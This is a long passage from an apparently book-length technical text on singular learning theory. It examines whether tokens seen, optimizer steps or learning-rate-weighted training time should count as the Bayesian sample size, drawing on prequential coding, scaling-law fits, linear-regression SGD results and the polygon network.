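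The size of this discount depends on how much context the model reads. The first form of Kavian and colleagues' bound also grows in proportion to the context length. A refined form removes that factor by using the mixing time of the whole context window instead of that of a single token. But two windows with different contents stay different until the old tokens have left, so this mixing time is at least as long as the window. If the window spans the full sequence, dividing the number of tokens by this mixing time gives at most the number of sequences.

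## The training loss curve as a running free energy

Liam Carroll, who wrote a series of introductory posts on singular learning theory, listed the gap between n and the number of steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as a fundamental open question. Leon Lang suggested in the comments that modern transformers close much of this gap because they often train only once on each piece of data. Carroll broadly agreed and thought this could be a very useful simplifying assumption.

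If the suggestion is right, the natural choice for n, the theory's sample size, is the number of tokens seen, which is the x-axis of an ordinary training curve. That conclusion requires that each token be new to the model when the model predicts it, that the optimizer update the weights roughly as a Bayesian learner would update its posterior, and that all the tokens come from one source.

### An exact identity for Bayesian learners

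The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a whole data set into one factor per observation:

p(x₁, …, x_n) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}).

For a Bayesian learner, each factor is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the posterior at that moment. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

F_n = Σ −log p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}).

The left side is the free energy. Each term on the right is the learner's loss on an observation it has not yet learned from. So the free energy is the area under a Bayesian learner's loss curve, and the loss on the next observation is the increase in free energy.

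Suppose a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's probability w of landing heads sees heads, heads, tails, heads. After h heads in i flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(i + 2), so it assigns the four observed flips probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. The losses are 0.69, 0.41, 1.39 and 0.51, which add up to 3.00, or log 20. The probability of the whole sequence, w³(1 − w), averages 1/20 over the prior, which also gives a loss of log 20. If the tail comes first, the losses are 0.69, 1.10, 0.69 and 0.51, with the same total.

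The identity also explains Watanabe's penalty. A Bayesian learner's expected loss after i observations is L(w₀) + λ/i, and the λ/i terms sum to about λ log n. The penalty is the total extra loss on predictions the learner made while still uncertain.

### Summed training loss as a code length

An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to transmit, so a sum of losses is the length of a message. The statistician Philip Dawid developed this approach in 1984 and called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied it to neural networks. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first block of data with the untrained network. Both then train on that block, the sender encodes the next block with the updated network, and they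 repeat this for the remaining blocks. At the end the receiver has all the data and the trained model, without the sender having transmitted any weights.

"The Description Length of Deep Learning Models" reports results on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes. Sending the 50,000 training labels without a model takes 166,000 bits. The best prequential code in the paper took 45,300 bits, including those needed to convey the model.

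With any optimizer, a single-pass training run produces such a code as a by-product, and its summed training loss is the message length. At the final loss of about 1.7 nats per token, Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion training tokens would take about 2.2 terabytes to encode, and the higher loss earlier in the run adds somewhat more. Whether the code length is also a free energy depends on how closely the optimizer resembles a Bayesian learner.

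### Testing the three premises

The premise that each token is new holds up best. Training software normally computes the loss on a batch before it updates the weights on that batch. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call this a central detail of the coding scheme, because it makes each training loss an estimate of the loss on unseen data. Duplicated documents and deliberately repeated sources, covered in a later chapter, break the premise for part of the data. Batching also weakens it slightly. In the example run, the same weights predict all 16 million tokens of a batch, whereas a Bayesian learner would update after every sequence. This hardly matters late in the run, when one batch is about a millionth of the data.

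The identity holds for any data in any order, because the chain rule does, but the λ/n form of the excess loss requires the data to come from a single source. If the mixture shifts from web text to source code halfway through training, the loss will probably fall because code is easier to predict, and you can't tell that fall from learning by looking at the curve alone. Even with a single source, the summed loss of a network trained with SGD depends on the order of the examples, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Shuffling the examples makes the sum noisy but doesn't change its expected value.

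The premise about Bayesian updating is the weakest. A Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior, but a training run has only one setting of the weights at a time. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, worked out when a sum of ordinary training losses can replace the Bayesian sum. They proved that if one draws a single setting from the current posterior before each observation and records its loss, the sum of these losses is on average at least as large as the free energy. The gap is the sum of the divergences from each posterior to the next, and averaging the predictions of several draws narrows it.

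This gap can be as large as the complexity penalty itself. In a regular model with d parameters that contains the true distribution, the divergence between successive posteriors is about d/(2i) after i observations, which adds up to (d/2) log n over the run. A complexity estimate based on the losses of single posterior draws would therefore be twice the true value.

Lyle and colleagues prove that gradient descent supplies the necessary posterior draws in two settings, Bayesian linear regression and the limit of infinitely wide neural networks. The procedure draws starting weights from the prior, trains to convergence on all the data so far, and repeats this as each observation arrives, which a single pass does not do. For ordinary networks trained by SGD, they conjecture that a similar link holds and support this with small experiments. Among networks trained on FashionMNIST, a data set of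 clothing images, those with a lower sum of training losses also had a lower test loss. This correlation is useful, but it doesn't show that the sum equals or bounds a free energy.

A learner that sees each observation once can come close to Bayesian behavior, as Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian online learning in the one-pass regime*, show. Their algorithm keeps a Gaussian approximation of the posterior, with a center θ and a precision matrix Ω. For each new observation it performs two updates:

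Ω ← Ω + (curvature of the new loss at θ)

θ ← θ − Ω⁻¹ · (gradient of the new loss at θ)

Because Ω grows in proportion to the number of observations, the t-th observation moves θ by an amount of order 1/t. Lee and colleagues prove that θ converges to the true parameters at the best possible rate and that the Gaussian correctly describes the remaining uncertainty. Their proof assumes that the model family contains the true distribution and that the one-pass phase starts near the true parameters. To get a good starting point, they first fit an initial batch in the usual way. The starting point can matter because this type of update can diverge. On √(x² + 1), whose minimum is at zero, each update turns x into −x³, so it diverges from any starting point more than 1 away from zero. In their logistic regression experiments, though, the method worked well without the initial batch fit.

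A pretraining run meets none of these conditions. It starts from random weights, the model family doesn't contain the true distribution of text, and the learning rate stays constant for most of the run instead of shrinking like 1/t. An optimizer also couldn't store Ω, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, and the posterior of a singular model isn't Gaussian.

### Reading a complexity off the curve

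If the premises held well enough, the excess loss after n tokens would be λ/n. Doubling the data would then halve the excess loss, and n times the excess loss would equal λ at every point on the curve.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) considers text in which each word depends only on the word before it. A learner that counts word pairs has an expected loss of E + B/D after D tokens, where E is the entropy of the text. If there are V words and every pair has nonzero probability, B is V(V − 1)/2. This is half the number of free probabilities in the learner's table, and therefore the table's learning coefficient.

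Transformers trained on language improve much more slowly. Researchers commonly fit their loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is a floor that no amount of either can get below. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) fits this formula to 20 results on DCLM, a public corpus of web text. With N and D in billions, the fit has E = 2.1116, B = 0.5357 and β = 0.2924. Doubling the data then removes only 18% of the data term B/D^β, compared with the 50% that λ/n would imply. The paper is about training with scarce data, where runs may reuse tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on educational web text for exactly one pass, and their exponent was about 0.5, which means that each doubling removes 29%.

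Under the DCLM fit, n times the excess loss grows like n^0.71, from about 0.54 billion at a billion tokens to 483 billion at the example run's 15 trillion. The second number is an extrapolation, because the fit comes from much smaller runs. It is also too large to be a learning coefficient, which is at most half the parameter count, or 50 billion for a model with 100 billion parameters. The product passes that limit at about 600 billion tokens.

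This reading of the curve is wrong even for a perfect Bayesian learner. In the polygon network from the first chapter, the pentagon, with an LLC of 7, still has the lower free energy at n = 400 on the two-term estimate, but its loss is 0.02055 above the hexagon's. The learner's excess loss over the best solution is therefore 0.02055 + 7/400, and 400 times that is 15.2, more than double the LLC. The extra 8.2 comes from the pentagon's higher loss, which no amount of data can reduce.

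There is a better way to read the curve. While the posterior sits in a region with loss ℓ and LLC λ, the free energy is nℓ + λ log n, leaving out the smaller terms, and the loss on the next observation is ℓ + λ/n. Subtract n times that loss from the free energy, and ℓ cancels:

F_n − n · (current loss) = λ(log n − 1).

In a plot, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the current loss. Computing it doesn't require knowing the loss floor, and the result doesn't depend on which regions the posterior passed through earlier. For the polygon network at n = 400, the area is 34.9, and dividing by (log 400) − 1 recovers the 7.

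*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) and Finzi and colleagues use the same area to estimate how much information a network trained by SGD has absorbed. Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on held-out data and call the result the excess description length. An older quantity, the surplus description length, instead subtracts the lowest loss the architecture could reach, which nobody knows for a language model.

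The table shows both readings applied to the DCLM fit, under the assumption that the loss within a single run follows the same curve as the final losses of separate runs.

| Tokens | Excess loss from limited data | n × excess loss | Area above the current loss (nats) | Area ÷ (log n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.536 | 0.54 billion | 0.22 billion | 11 million |
| 100 billion | 0.139 | 13.9 billion | 5.8 billion | 240 million |
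| 1 trillion | 0.071 | 71 billion | 29 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 483 billion | 200 billion | 6.8 billion |

The numbers in the last column are possible for a large model, but they grow about 600-fold. (Counting sequences instead of tokens in the logarithm would raise the bottom entry from 6.8 to 9.8 billion.) So λ log n with a fixed λ does not describe the curve on either reading, and one learning coefficient can't summarize a whole run. This doesn't refute the Bayesian account, in which the posterior should move to more complex regions as n grows. Direct estimates of the LLC, such as those for the open Pythia models, come from a different procedure, so they would be a separate check on these numbers.

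### Confounds in the measured curve

The unknown floor is the easiest confound to quantify. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* also fits the formula to part of its data, to test how well it extrapolates. That fit has a floor of 1.6310 instead of 2.1116 and an exponent of 0.1926 instead of 0.2924. For a model with a billion parameters and a billion tokens, the two fits predict nearly the same loss, 2.75 and 2.78. At 15 trillion tokens, n times the excess loss is 2.3 trillion under the partial-data fit and 0.48 trillion under the other. The area above the current loss differs less between the fits, at 0.55 and 0.20 trillion.

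Leaving the floor out is worse. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that it can more than halve the fitted exponent. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor underpredicted the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats. Subtracting the losses of runs with different amounts of data avoids the problem, because the floor cancels. *Predictable Scale* (2025) uses this method and finds that the differences follow a power law in the number of tokens, with an average R² of 0.98 across model sizes. The good fit alone doesn't count against λ/n, which is also a power law, with an exponent of 1, but the fitted exponents do, because they are well below 1.

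Finite model size is a second source of error. The formula adds a term for size to a term for data, which assumes that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. Barkeshli and colleagues find that this often fits significantly worse than a separate floor and exponent for each model size. With separate fits, the floor also includes the loss from whatever a small model can't learn, so "excess loss" means loss above what that particular model could reach.

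Optimization error affects the area most. Suppose decaying the learning rate over the last tenth of the example run lowers the loss by 0.05 nats. The loss on each of the first 13.5 trillion tokens is then another 0.05 nats above the final loss, which adds 675 billion nats to the area. That is more than three times the 200 billion in the table, and it is unrelated to the complexity of the final weights. Switching to an easier mixture of text near the end would also increase the area in this way.

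Barkeshli and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the learner from that of the data. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges. The only thing to learn from these data is a finite table of transitions, and the excess loss of a learner that counted transitions would fall as 1/n. The transformers' excess loss fell more slowly, as about n^-0.75 with a separate floor for each model size, so n times the excess loss kept growing, roughly like n^0.25. Because the table is finite, that growth must come from the transformer or its training rather than from an endless supply of finer structure in the data. Some of the growth on real text may have the same cause.

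### How the sum depends on SGD

The identity holds for a Bayesian learner's losses, but the summed loss of a pretraining run depends on the optimizer. Donoway and colleagues point out that a higher learning rate might lead to a better final model but a larger sum, because the early predictions are worse, while a lower one might do the reverse. The free energy is the same in both cases, because the architecture, the data and the prior over weights are the same.

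SGD's sum may even be smaller than the free energy. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier also used a variational code, which approximates the posterior and gives an upper bound on the Bayesian code length. It came to 89,000 bits, about twice the length of the prequential code. Poor approximation could explain the difference, but they also consider that the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the one from ordinary training. For regular models, the Bayesian and prequential codes provably agree to leading order, and both have the (d/2) log n penalty. The proofs require conditions such as identifiable parameters and data that come from the model, and Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of them.

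The area above the final loss has a similar problem as a measure of the information in the model alone. Finzi and colleagues use it but say it isn't rigorous. The total code length is only an upper bound on the information in the data and model together, and the final model's loss is only an upper bound on the information in the data given the model. Subtracting one upper bound from the other doesn't give a bound. Finzi and colleagues compared the area with a stricter method, which trains a second model on text sampled from the first and counts only the bits needed to steer that sampling. The area was typically several times larger, but the two measures ranked data sets in mostly the same order.

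Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected difference between the summed first-encounter loss and the final model's loss on the same data is at least the description length of the trained weights. They define that length by how the weights vary when the labels and the randomness of training vary, not by a Bayesian prior. The theorem requires, roughly, that the final model fits its training labels almost perfectly. In their experiments on 540 image classifiers, the difference had a 0.92 correlation with the gap between training and test loss. On a harder data set, three badly underfitted networks had a negative difference, which can't be an upper bound on a description length. A language model that finishes near 2 nats per token is far from fitting its training data perfectly, and Yang and colleagues leave large-scale pretraining to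 future work.

The early part of the run is a further difficulty. Blier and Ollivier describe a "catch-up" problem, in which bad early predictions remain in the cumulative code length after the model has improved. One of their CIFAR-10 networks predicted labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but its cumulative code length stayed worse than chance until 5,000. A Bayesian learner's early losses reflect its prior, while SGD's also reflect the initialization, the learning-rate warmup and the batch size. In the example run, a warmup of 2,000 steps would cover 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the data. If the loss on those tokens averaged 1 nat above its final value, they would add 32 billion nats to the area under the loss curve, slightly more than λ log n for a learning coefficient of one billion.

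## Optimizer steps and training time as the sample size

A token count leaves out how often the optimizer updated the weights and how far it moved them. The example run takes 940,000 steps, one for every 16 million tokens, so counting steps gives a far smaller sample size than counting tokens. We can refine the step count by weighting each step by its learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over a run is its training time, which equals the number of steps times the learning rate if the rate is constant.

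Suppose the example run copies Instella-MoE's learning-rate schedule, which peaks at 0.0004, with a linear final decay over the last tenth of the steps. Its training time is then about 359, and the decay phase contributes only 6% of that. This isn't a count of observations. With plain SGD, multiplying the loss by ten makes every step ten times as long, so a training time is meaningful only relative to the steepness of the loss. Even that relationship fails for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight.

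### Why a stopped run misses weak patterns

If a single weight w has excess loss ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the optimum and h is the curvature, its gradient is h(w − w*). A gradient step with learning rate η therefore multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − ηh. After t steps, about exp(−ηht) of the original distance remains.

With η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the training time is 1,000. A weight with curvature 0.1 has essentially reached its optimum by then. One with curvature 0.001 still has 37% of its initial distance left to cover, and one with curvature 0.00001 has 99%.

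Batch size doesn't appear in this calculation. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient but doesn't make a tiny gradient any larger. A run that stops after 10,000 steps therefore leaves the weakest pattern almost unlearned, however many tokens each batch held. Raising the learning rate helps only up to a point, because the steepest direction diverges once ηh exceeds 2.

The optimizer learns directions whose curvature is above roughly 1/(training time). This is much like the Bayesian posterior, which is barely affected by differences in loss much smaller than 1/n, and this similarity is the best reason to treat training time as the sample size.

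### One pass of linear regression

Linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of inputs x, is simple enough to solve with the random error included. The solution depends on the data spectrum, which is the list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, of the matrix formed by averaging the products of all pairs of inputs over the data. Each eigenvector i is a direction in the space of inputs, and its eigenvalue h_i is the mean squared size of the data along that direction. If the inputs marked which word occurs in a text, common words would have large eigenvalues and rare words small ones.

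Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, studied SGD that takes N independent examples one at a time, uses each once, and outputs the average of the weights over the whole run. The model may have more weights than examples. Let k be the number of eigenvalues that are at least 1/(ηN). Up to constant factors, the excess loss is the sum of

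bias = (1/η²N²) · Σ_{i≤k} w_i²/h_i + Σ_{i>k} h_i·w_i²

variance = σ² · (k/N + η²N · Σ_{i>k} h_i²).

Here w_i is the true weight along direction i, σ² is the variance of the noise in y, and training starts from zero. (A further variance term, from the randomness of the inputs, is small in the example below.) The bias is the loss that would remain even if SGD used exact gradients. It shrinks like 1/N² in the first k directions and stays at its initial value in the rest. The variance is the loss added by fitting noise, and it comes mostly from the k directions that SGD has learned.

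Zou and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so this cutoff doesn't result from a loose proof. The upper bound holds only if the learning rate is below a limit set by the sum of the eigenvalues.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 1/i², a power law with exponent 2, every true weight has size 1, the noise has variance 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and N is one million. The cutoff is 1/100,000, so the first 316 eigenvalues are above it. The bias is 0.0011 from the first 316 directions and 0.0032 from the others, or 0.0042 in total. The variance is about 0.0004. With four times the data, SGD learns 632 directions, and the bias and variance both halve.

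The excess loss falls as N^-0.5 in this example, about the same exponent that Barkeshli and colleagues found for small transformers on web text. One matching exponent is weak evidence that language has such a spectrum. But the example shows that n times the excess loss can keep growing in a model with no phase transitions. The k/N in the variance has the same form as the λ/n of a regular model with k parameters, and k grows with training time.

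A real model also has a limited number of weights. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, gave the learner only M random combinations of the inputs. For a spectrum with exponent a and true weights of equal typical size, the excess loss is then of order

M^−(a−1) + (ηN)^−(a−1)/a.

For a = 2, the predicted exponents are 1 for model size and 0.5 for data, and simulations gave 1.07 and 0.49. For a = 1.5, the predicted exponents are 0.5 and 0.33, and simulations gave 0.54 and 0.34.

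This formula has no variance term, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the same reason explains why fits to language models need no term that grows with model size. They say the variance shrinks strictly faster than the other terms. But in their formulas, the ratio of variance to bias is the learning rate times a constant as long as the model has directions left to learn. A constant learning rate therefore makes the variance small relative to the bias but doesn't make it shrink faster.

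Their learning-rate schedule is a good argument for using training time rather than the number of steps as the sample size. It halves the rate at regular intervals, about log₂ N times over the run. The rates add up to a training time of about 2ηN/log₂ N, which for a million steps is a tenth of what a constant rate η would give. Their theorem therefore contains N/log N in place of N.

### Separating steps from samples

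With one example per step and one pass through the data, the number of steps equals the number of samples, so these results don't show which of them matters. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, separate the two by drawing each step's example at random from a fixed set of N, for L steps in all, where L can be much larger than N. They also let the importance of the directions vary. If SGD has learned nothing about direction i, that direction contributes i^−b to the loss, so when b is small, the weak directions still hold a lot of the signal.

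The number of learned directions is about (ηL)^(1/a), so it depends on the number of steps. The variance is this number divided by N, so it depends on both steps and samples. The same two formulas hold for plain gradient descent, which averages over all N examples at every step, so the comparison extends to very large batches.

The table uses a = 2, b = 1.5, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and noise of variance 1. The initial excess loss is 2.61. The two loss columns give only the leading terms.

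| Steps | Samples | Directions learned | Loss left in the other directions | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all samples in each step) | 1 million | 10 | 0.62 | 0.00001 |
| 1 million (one sample per step) | 1 million | 316 | 0.11 | 0.0003 |
| 100 million (one sample per step) | 1 million | 3,162 | 0.036 | 0.003 |
| 1 million (all samples in each step) | 100 million | 316 | 0.11 | 0.000003 |

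After a thousand steps on a million samples, the model has learned ten directions, although the data contain enough information to learn thousands. Increasing the sample size to 100 million without adding steps cuts the random error by a factor of 100 but doesn't change the much larger error from the directions not yet learned.

Drawing examples at random adds another error, the difference between SGD's weights and those of gradient descent on the same data. This error shrinks as the learning rate does and is at most of the same order as the other errors here. Lin and colleagues show that when b is no larger than a, repeated data act like fresh data for up to about N^(a/b − 1) passes, which is 100 passes for a million samples in this example. Their simulations, with the same a and b and 1,000 weights, gave exponents close to the predicted −0.25 for one pass and −0.33 for the best number of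 passes. The chapter after next discusses how far this carries over to repeated text. Their analysis covers one example per step, and they leave larger batches, momentum and Adam to future work.

We can ask how many samples n a Bayesian learner with the correct prior for this problem would need to match a given run. After n samples, it has learned direction i if the data carry more information about that direction than the prior does, which happens when n·i^−b > 1. It therefore learns roughly n^(1/b) directions. A single pass of SGD over a million samples at a learning rate of 0.1 learns 316 directions regardless of b.

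| b | Directions the posterior learns from 1 million samples | n at which the posterior learns 316 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 1.8 million |

Training time equals the Bayesian n only in the middle row, where the true weights have the same typical size in every direction. For b = 1.5, the run is equivalent to a Bayesian n of only 5,600, because SGD is slow to learn weak directions that are important under the prior. For b = 2.5, SGD learns more directions than a Bayesian learner would from a million samples. Lin and colleagues (2024) find that the best learning rate for such easy tasks decreases as N grows. For a million samples, it is of order 0.06, which lowers the number of learned directions to about 250, the same as for the Bayesian learner.

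So even in linear regression, the number of steps and the learning rate alone don't determine the right n. The right n also depends on how the signal is spread over the spectrum, which nobody knows for text.

### The golden path hypothesis

The regression results don't settle whether noise from small batches leads a neural network to an entirely different solution, which could happen in a loss landscape with many valleys. If it did, two runs with the same number of steps but different batch sizes would learn different things, and the number of steps would be a poor measure of training time.

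Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared batch sizes at equal numbers of steps in online learning, their term for training that sees each example once. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-5m (5 million synthetic images), a larger one on ImageNet, and GPT-2 small on C4, a corpus of web text. ImageNet is too small for a single pass, so they approximated one with ten passes over randomly altered images. On all three tasks, larger batches gave a lower loss at the same step. When they reused a small data set many times, smaller batches eventually did better.

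The more telling experiment changes the batch size partway through. GPT-2 small trained with 64 sequences per batch for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve as a model trained with 512 throughout, but some steps behind. On CIFAR-5m there was no delay. When the switch was from large batches to small ones, the loss jumped up and then followed the curve of a small-batch run, again with a shift for GPT-2.

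Vyas and colleagues' golden path hypothesis is that SGD in a single pass follows the path of noiseless gradient descent, with noise on top. They also compared models' predictions by the average difference between their probabilities. A model that switched from small to large batches differed from a large-batch model at the same loss by about as much as two large-batch models with different random seeds differed from each other.

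This supports measuring a run's progress in steps rather than tokens, but steps are only a rough measure. At the same number of steps, GPT-2's run with 64 sequences per batch was behind its run with 512, so noise slows progress. Counting samples does not work either. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m losses against images seen, larger batches did worse because they had taken fewer steps on the same amount of data. How much noise slows progress depends on the learning rate and the batch size, which the next chapter combines into an effective sample size.

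They say the hypothesis fails for repeated data and in toy loss landscapes where noise helps the optimizer escape a sharp minimum. In its simple form, it also fails for the weights themselves, since two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. A little weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even in a single pass, so regularization can still matter without overfitting.

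The scale is another limit. The larger GPT-2 batches held about a million tokens, for a total of 5 billion over 4,800 steps. The example run uses 16 times as many tokens per step and 3,000 times as many in total. I expect that batch size to reduce the noise and keep the run even closer to the noiseless path, but these experiments don't test it.

### Sequential learning in classification and deep linear networks

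Language models learn by classification, not regression. In *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026) solved a simple version with K classes, each centred on its own direction in the input space. Class frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do. The eigenvalue for each class is its frequency, plus a constant if the inputs are noisy.

Gradient descent learns the classes from most to least common, and class i takes a training time of about (log K)/(frequency of i), where K is the number of classes. With K = 2,048 and frequencies proportional to 1/i², the most common class makes up 61% of the examples. Without noise in the inputs, the model gives this class a probability of one half after a training time of about 14. The hundredth most common class makes up 0.006% of the examples and needs about 142,000. In this example, the loss stays near log K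 until the model learns the first class, then falls as t^(−0.5), where t is the training time, and finally as K/t once the model has learned most classes.

Tsiolis and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD follows the same law, with training time equal to learning rate times steps. For these frequencies, the largest learning rate the proof allows shrinks at least as fast as T^-2.5, where T is the training time at the end of the run. The proof also holds only up to a T inversely proportional to the noise in the inputs. In their numerical solutions, the loss with noisy inputs followed the noise-free curve for a while and then fell more slowly than predicted.

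Deep linear networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. They can only compute linear functions, but their training is nonlinear, with plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. The network learns a target matrix one component at a time, in order of strength. For two layers and a component of strength s, the network's estimate u follows

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is its initial value. If u₀ is 0.001, a component of strength 1 is half learned at t = 3.5, and a component of strength 0.1 at t = 23. If u₀ is a millionth, the stronger component takes until 6.9, twice as long. The time to learn something therefore depends on how small the weights were at the start, which has no counterpart in the Bayesian n.

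*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds SGD's noise to this analysis. The order of learning stayed the same, but in the paper's simulations each component took longer to appear than with plain gradient descent. The equations assume that the layers stay aligned and balanced, but experiments without these assumptions gave qualitatively similar results. Like the experiments on GPT-2, this suggests that training time determines the order of events more reliably than when they happen.

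### What n and steps each change in the polygon network

Chen and colleagues ran both SGD and Bayesian learning on the polygon network from the first chapter, so we can compare steps directly with the Bayesian n. For the posterior, they sampled weights at many values of n, without an optimizer. For SGD, they made 4,500 passes through a fixed set of 1,000 examples in batches of 20, at a learning rate of 0.005. So n stayed at 1,000 through 225,000 steps and a training time of 1,125.

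SGD's loss curve had plateaus at the same polygons that dominate the posterior, separated by sudden drops. The estimated LLC rose at each drop. These runs started near a four-sided solution to make drops easier to see, but fewer than ten of 30 random seeds produced one. The longest sequence went from a version of the square to the pentagon, then to a variant of the pentagon that outputs the average value of the feature it ignores instead of zero.

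That last move shows that n and training steps have different effects. The variant has a loss of 0.06180 against the pentagon's 0.06874, and an LLC of 8.5 against 7. By the formula Chen and colleagues use, its free energy falls below the pentagon's only when n reaches about 1,600. At n = 1,000, the posterior should still favour the plain pentagon by about 30 to 1. SGD moved to the variant anyway, because it lowers the loss whenever it can and has no penalty for complexity.

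The hexagon is the reverse case. At n = 1,000, well past the point where it becomes more probable than the pentagon, the same formula puts the odds at about 1,700 to 1 in its favour. Yet SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon in 225,000 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that such regions may be far apart or separated by high loss barriers, which would make the move very unlikely at each step.

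They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, a link between the two kinds of learning that allows for this. It says that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another during training, the posterior makes the same move at some n, though the converse need not hold. For example, the move from the square to the pentagon has a predicted Bayesian counterpart at n of about 380. Most of the other moves they saw have one too. Two cases at small n were inconclusive because small errors in the LLC or the constant terms could remove the crossing.

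If SGD's moves come in the same order as the posterior's, the hypothesis also predicts that, ignoring the constants, each move reduces the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. The reduction per unit of LLC is 0.0177 from square to pentagon and 0.0046 from pentagon to variant, as predicted. However, the hypothesis doesn't give a conversion between steps and samples, and the pentagon's variant shows that SGD can reach a solution before its data set is large enough for the posterior to favour that solution.

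### Solutions that a run may never reach

In linear regression, a limited number of steps only leaves weak directions partly learned, and more steps would always continue to learn them. When the loss landscape has barriers, the best solution may lie in another region. Barriers don't affect the posterior at a given n, because it doesn't depend on the path taken, but an optimizer has to reach the solution from where it is. Corlouer and colleagues cite earlier work in which SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner, gets stuck along flat directions, where many parameter settings give the same loss.

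Similarly, under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier. Suppose each optimizer step has a probability of e^−B of crossing a barrier of height B, in suitable units. A run of 940,000 steps would typically cross barriers up to about log 940,000, or 13.8, and doubling the run would raise this only to 14.4. But the free-energy advantage of a more accurate solution grows roughly in proportion to n, so a run could be far beyond the critical sample size for a solution and still have little chance of finding it.

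Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a law of this type on grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, gets unseen examples right. The proposed law is

delay ∝ exp(β_eff · ΔF),

where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing network, and β_eff depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

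The networks learned to add two numbers modulo 53 from 40% of all possible pairs. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. Among those, the logarithm of the delay had a consistent downward trend against ΔF, but R² was low. Lakkapragada counts the trend as agreement with the formula. The signs are confusing, though, because with a positive β_eff the formula as written predicts an upward trend.

Leaving out the other 332 networks could also distort the fit. Some might have grokked with more steps, so they resemble patients who are still alive when a survival study ends. Dropping them removes the longest delays, which would be the most useful for testing an exponential law.

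The second test used 60 small autoencoders of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied. The trend was upward, but it was downward with a cruder method of detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. A more basic problem with both tests is that they use the difference in free energy between the start and the end, while the Arrhenius law concerns the barrier in between. That barrier can be very high or almost absent whatever the difference is. Lakkapragada leaves a method for estimating the barrier to future work, so the exponential law for grokking remains a guess.

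## Learning rate and batch size as an effective sample size

We can infer from the number of optimizer steps which patterns a run has had time to learn, but not how noisy each step is, which depends on the learning rate and the batch size. The learning rate also determines how many past batches still influence the weights. In simple models, we get the same formula for an effective sample size whether we derive it from the noise or from the number of batches that still influence the weights.

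### A learning rate that counts every observation equally

Suppose we want to average a stream of numbers without storing them. We keep an estimate w and correct it whenever a number x arrives:

w ← w + η·(x − w).

A gradient step on the loss ½(x − w)² with learning rate η moves the estimate w a fraction η of the way toward the number x. If η is 1/t for the t-th number, w is always the plain average of the numbers so far. For the numbers 4, 6 and 11, the estimates are then 4, 5 and 7. If η stays at ½ after the first number, the estimates are 4, 5 and 8, because the last estimate gives the 11 a weight of ½ and the 4 and the 6 a weight of ¼ each.

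*Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) proved a general version of this. The optimizer, online natural gradient, takes one observation at a time and multiplies its gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which lengthens the steps in flat directions of the loss and shortens them in steep ones.

A Kalman filter estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, such as a vehicle's position from satellite signals. Like the one-pass algorithm of Lee and colleagues, it keeps a Gaussian approximation of the posterior and updates it after every measurement. Ollivier treats the model's weights as a hidden quantity that never changes and the training observations as measurements of it. He proves that online natural gradient with learning rate 1/(t + 1) at step t produces the same weights at every step as the extended Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear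 models.

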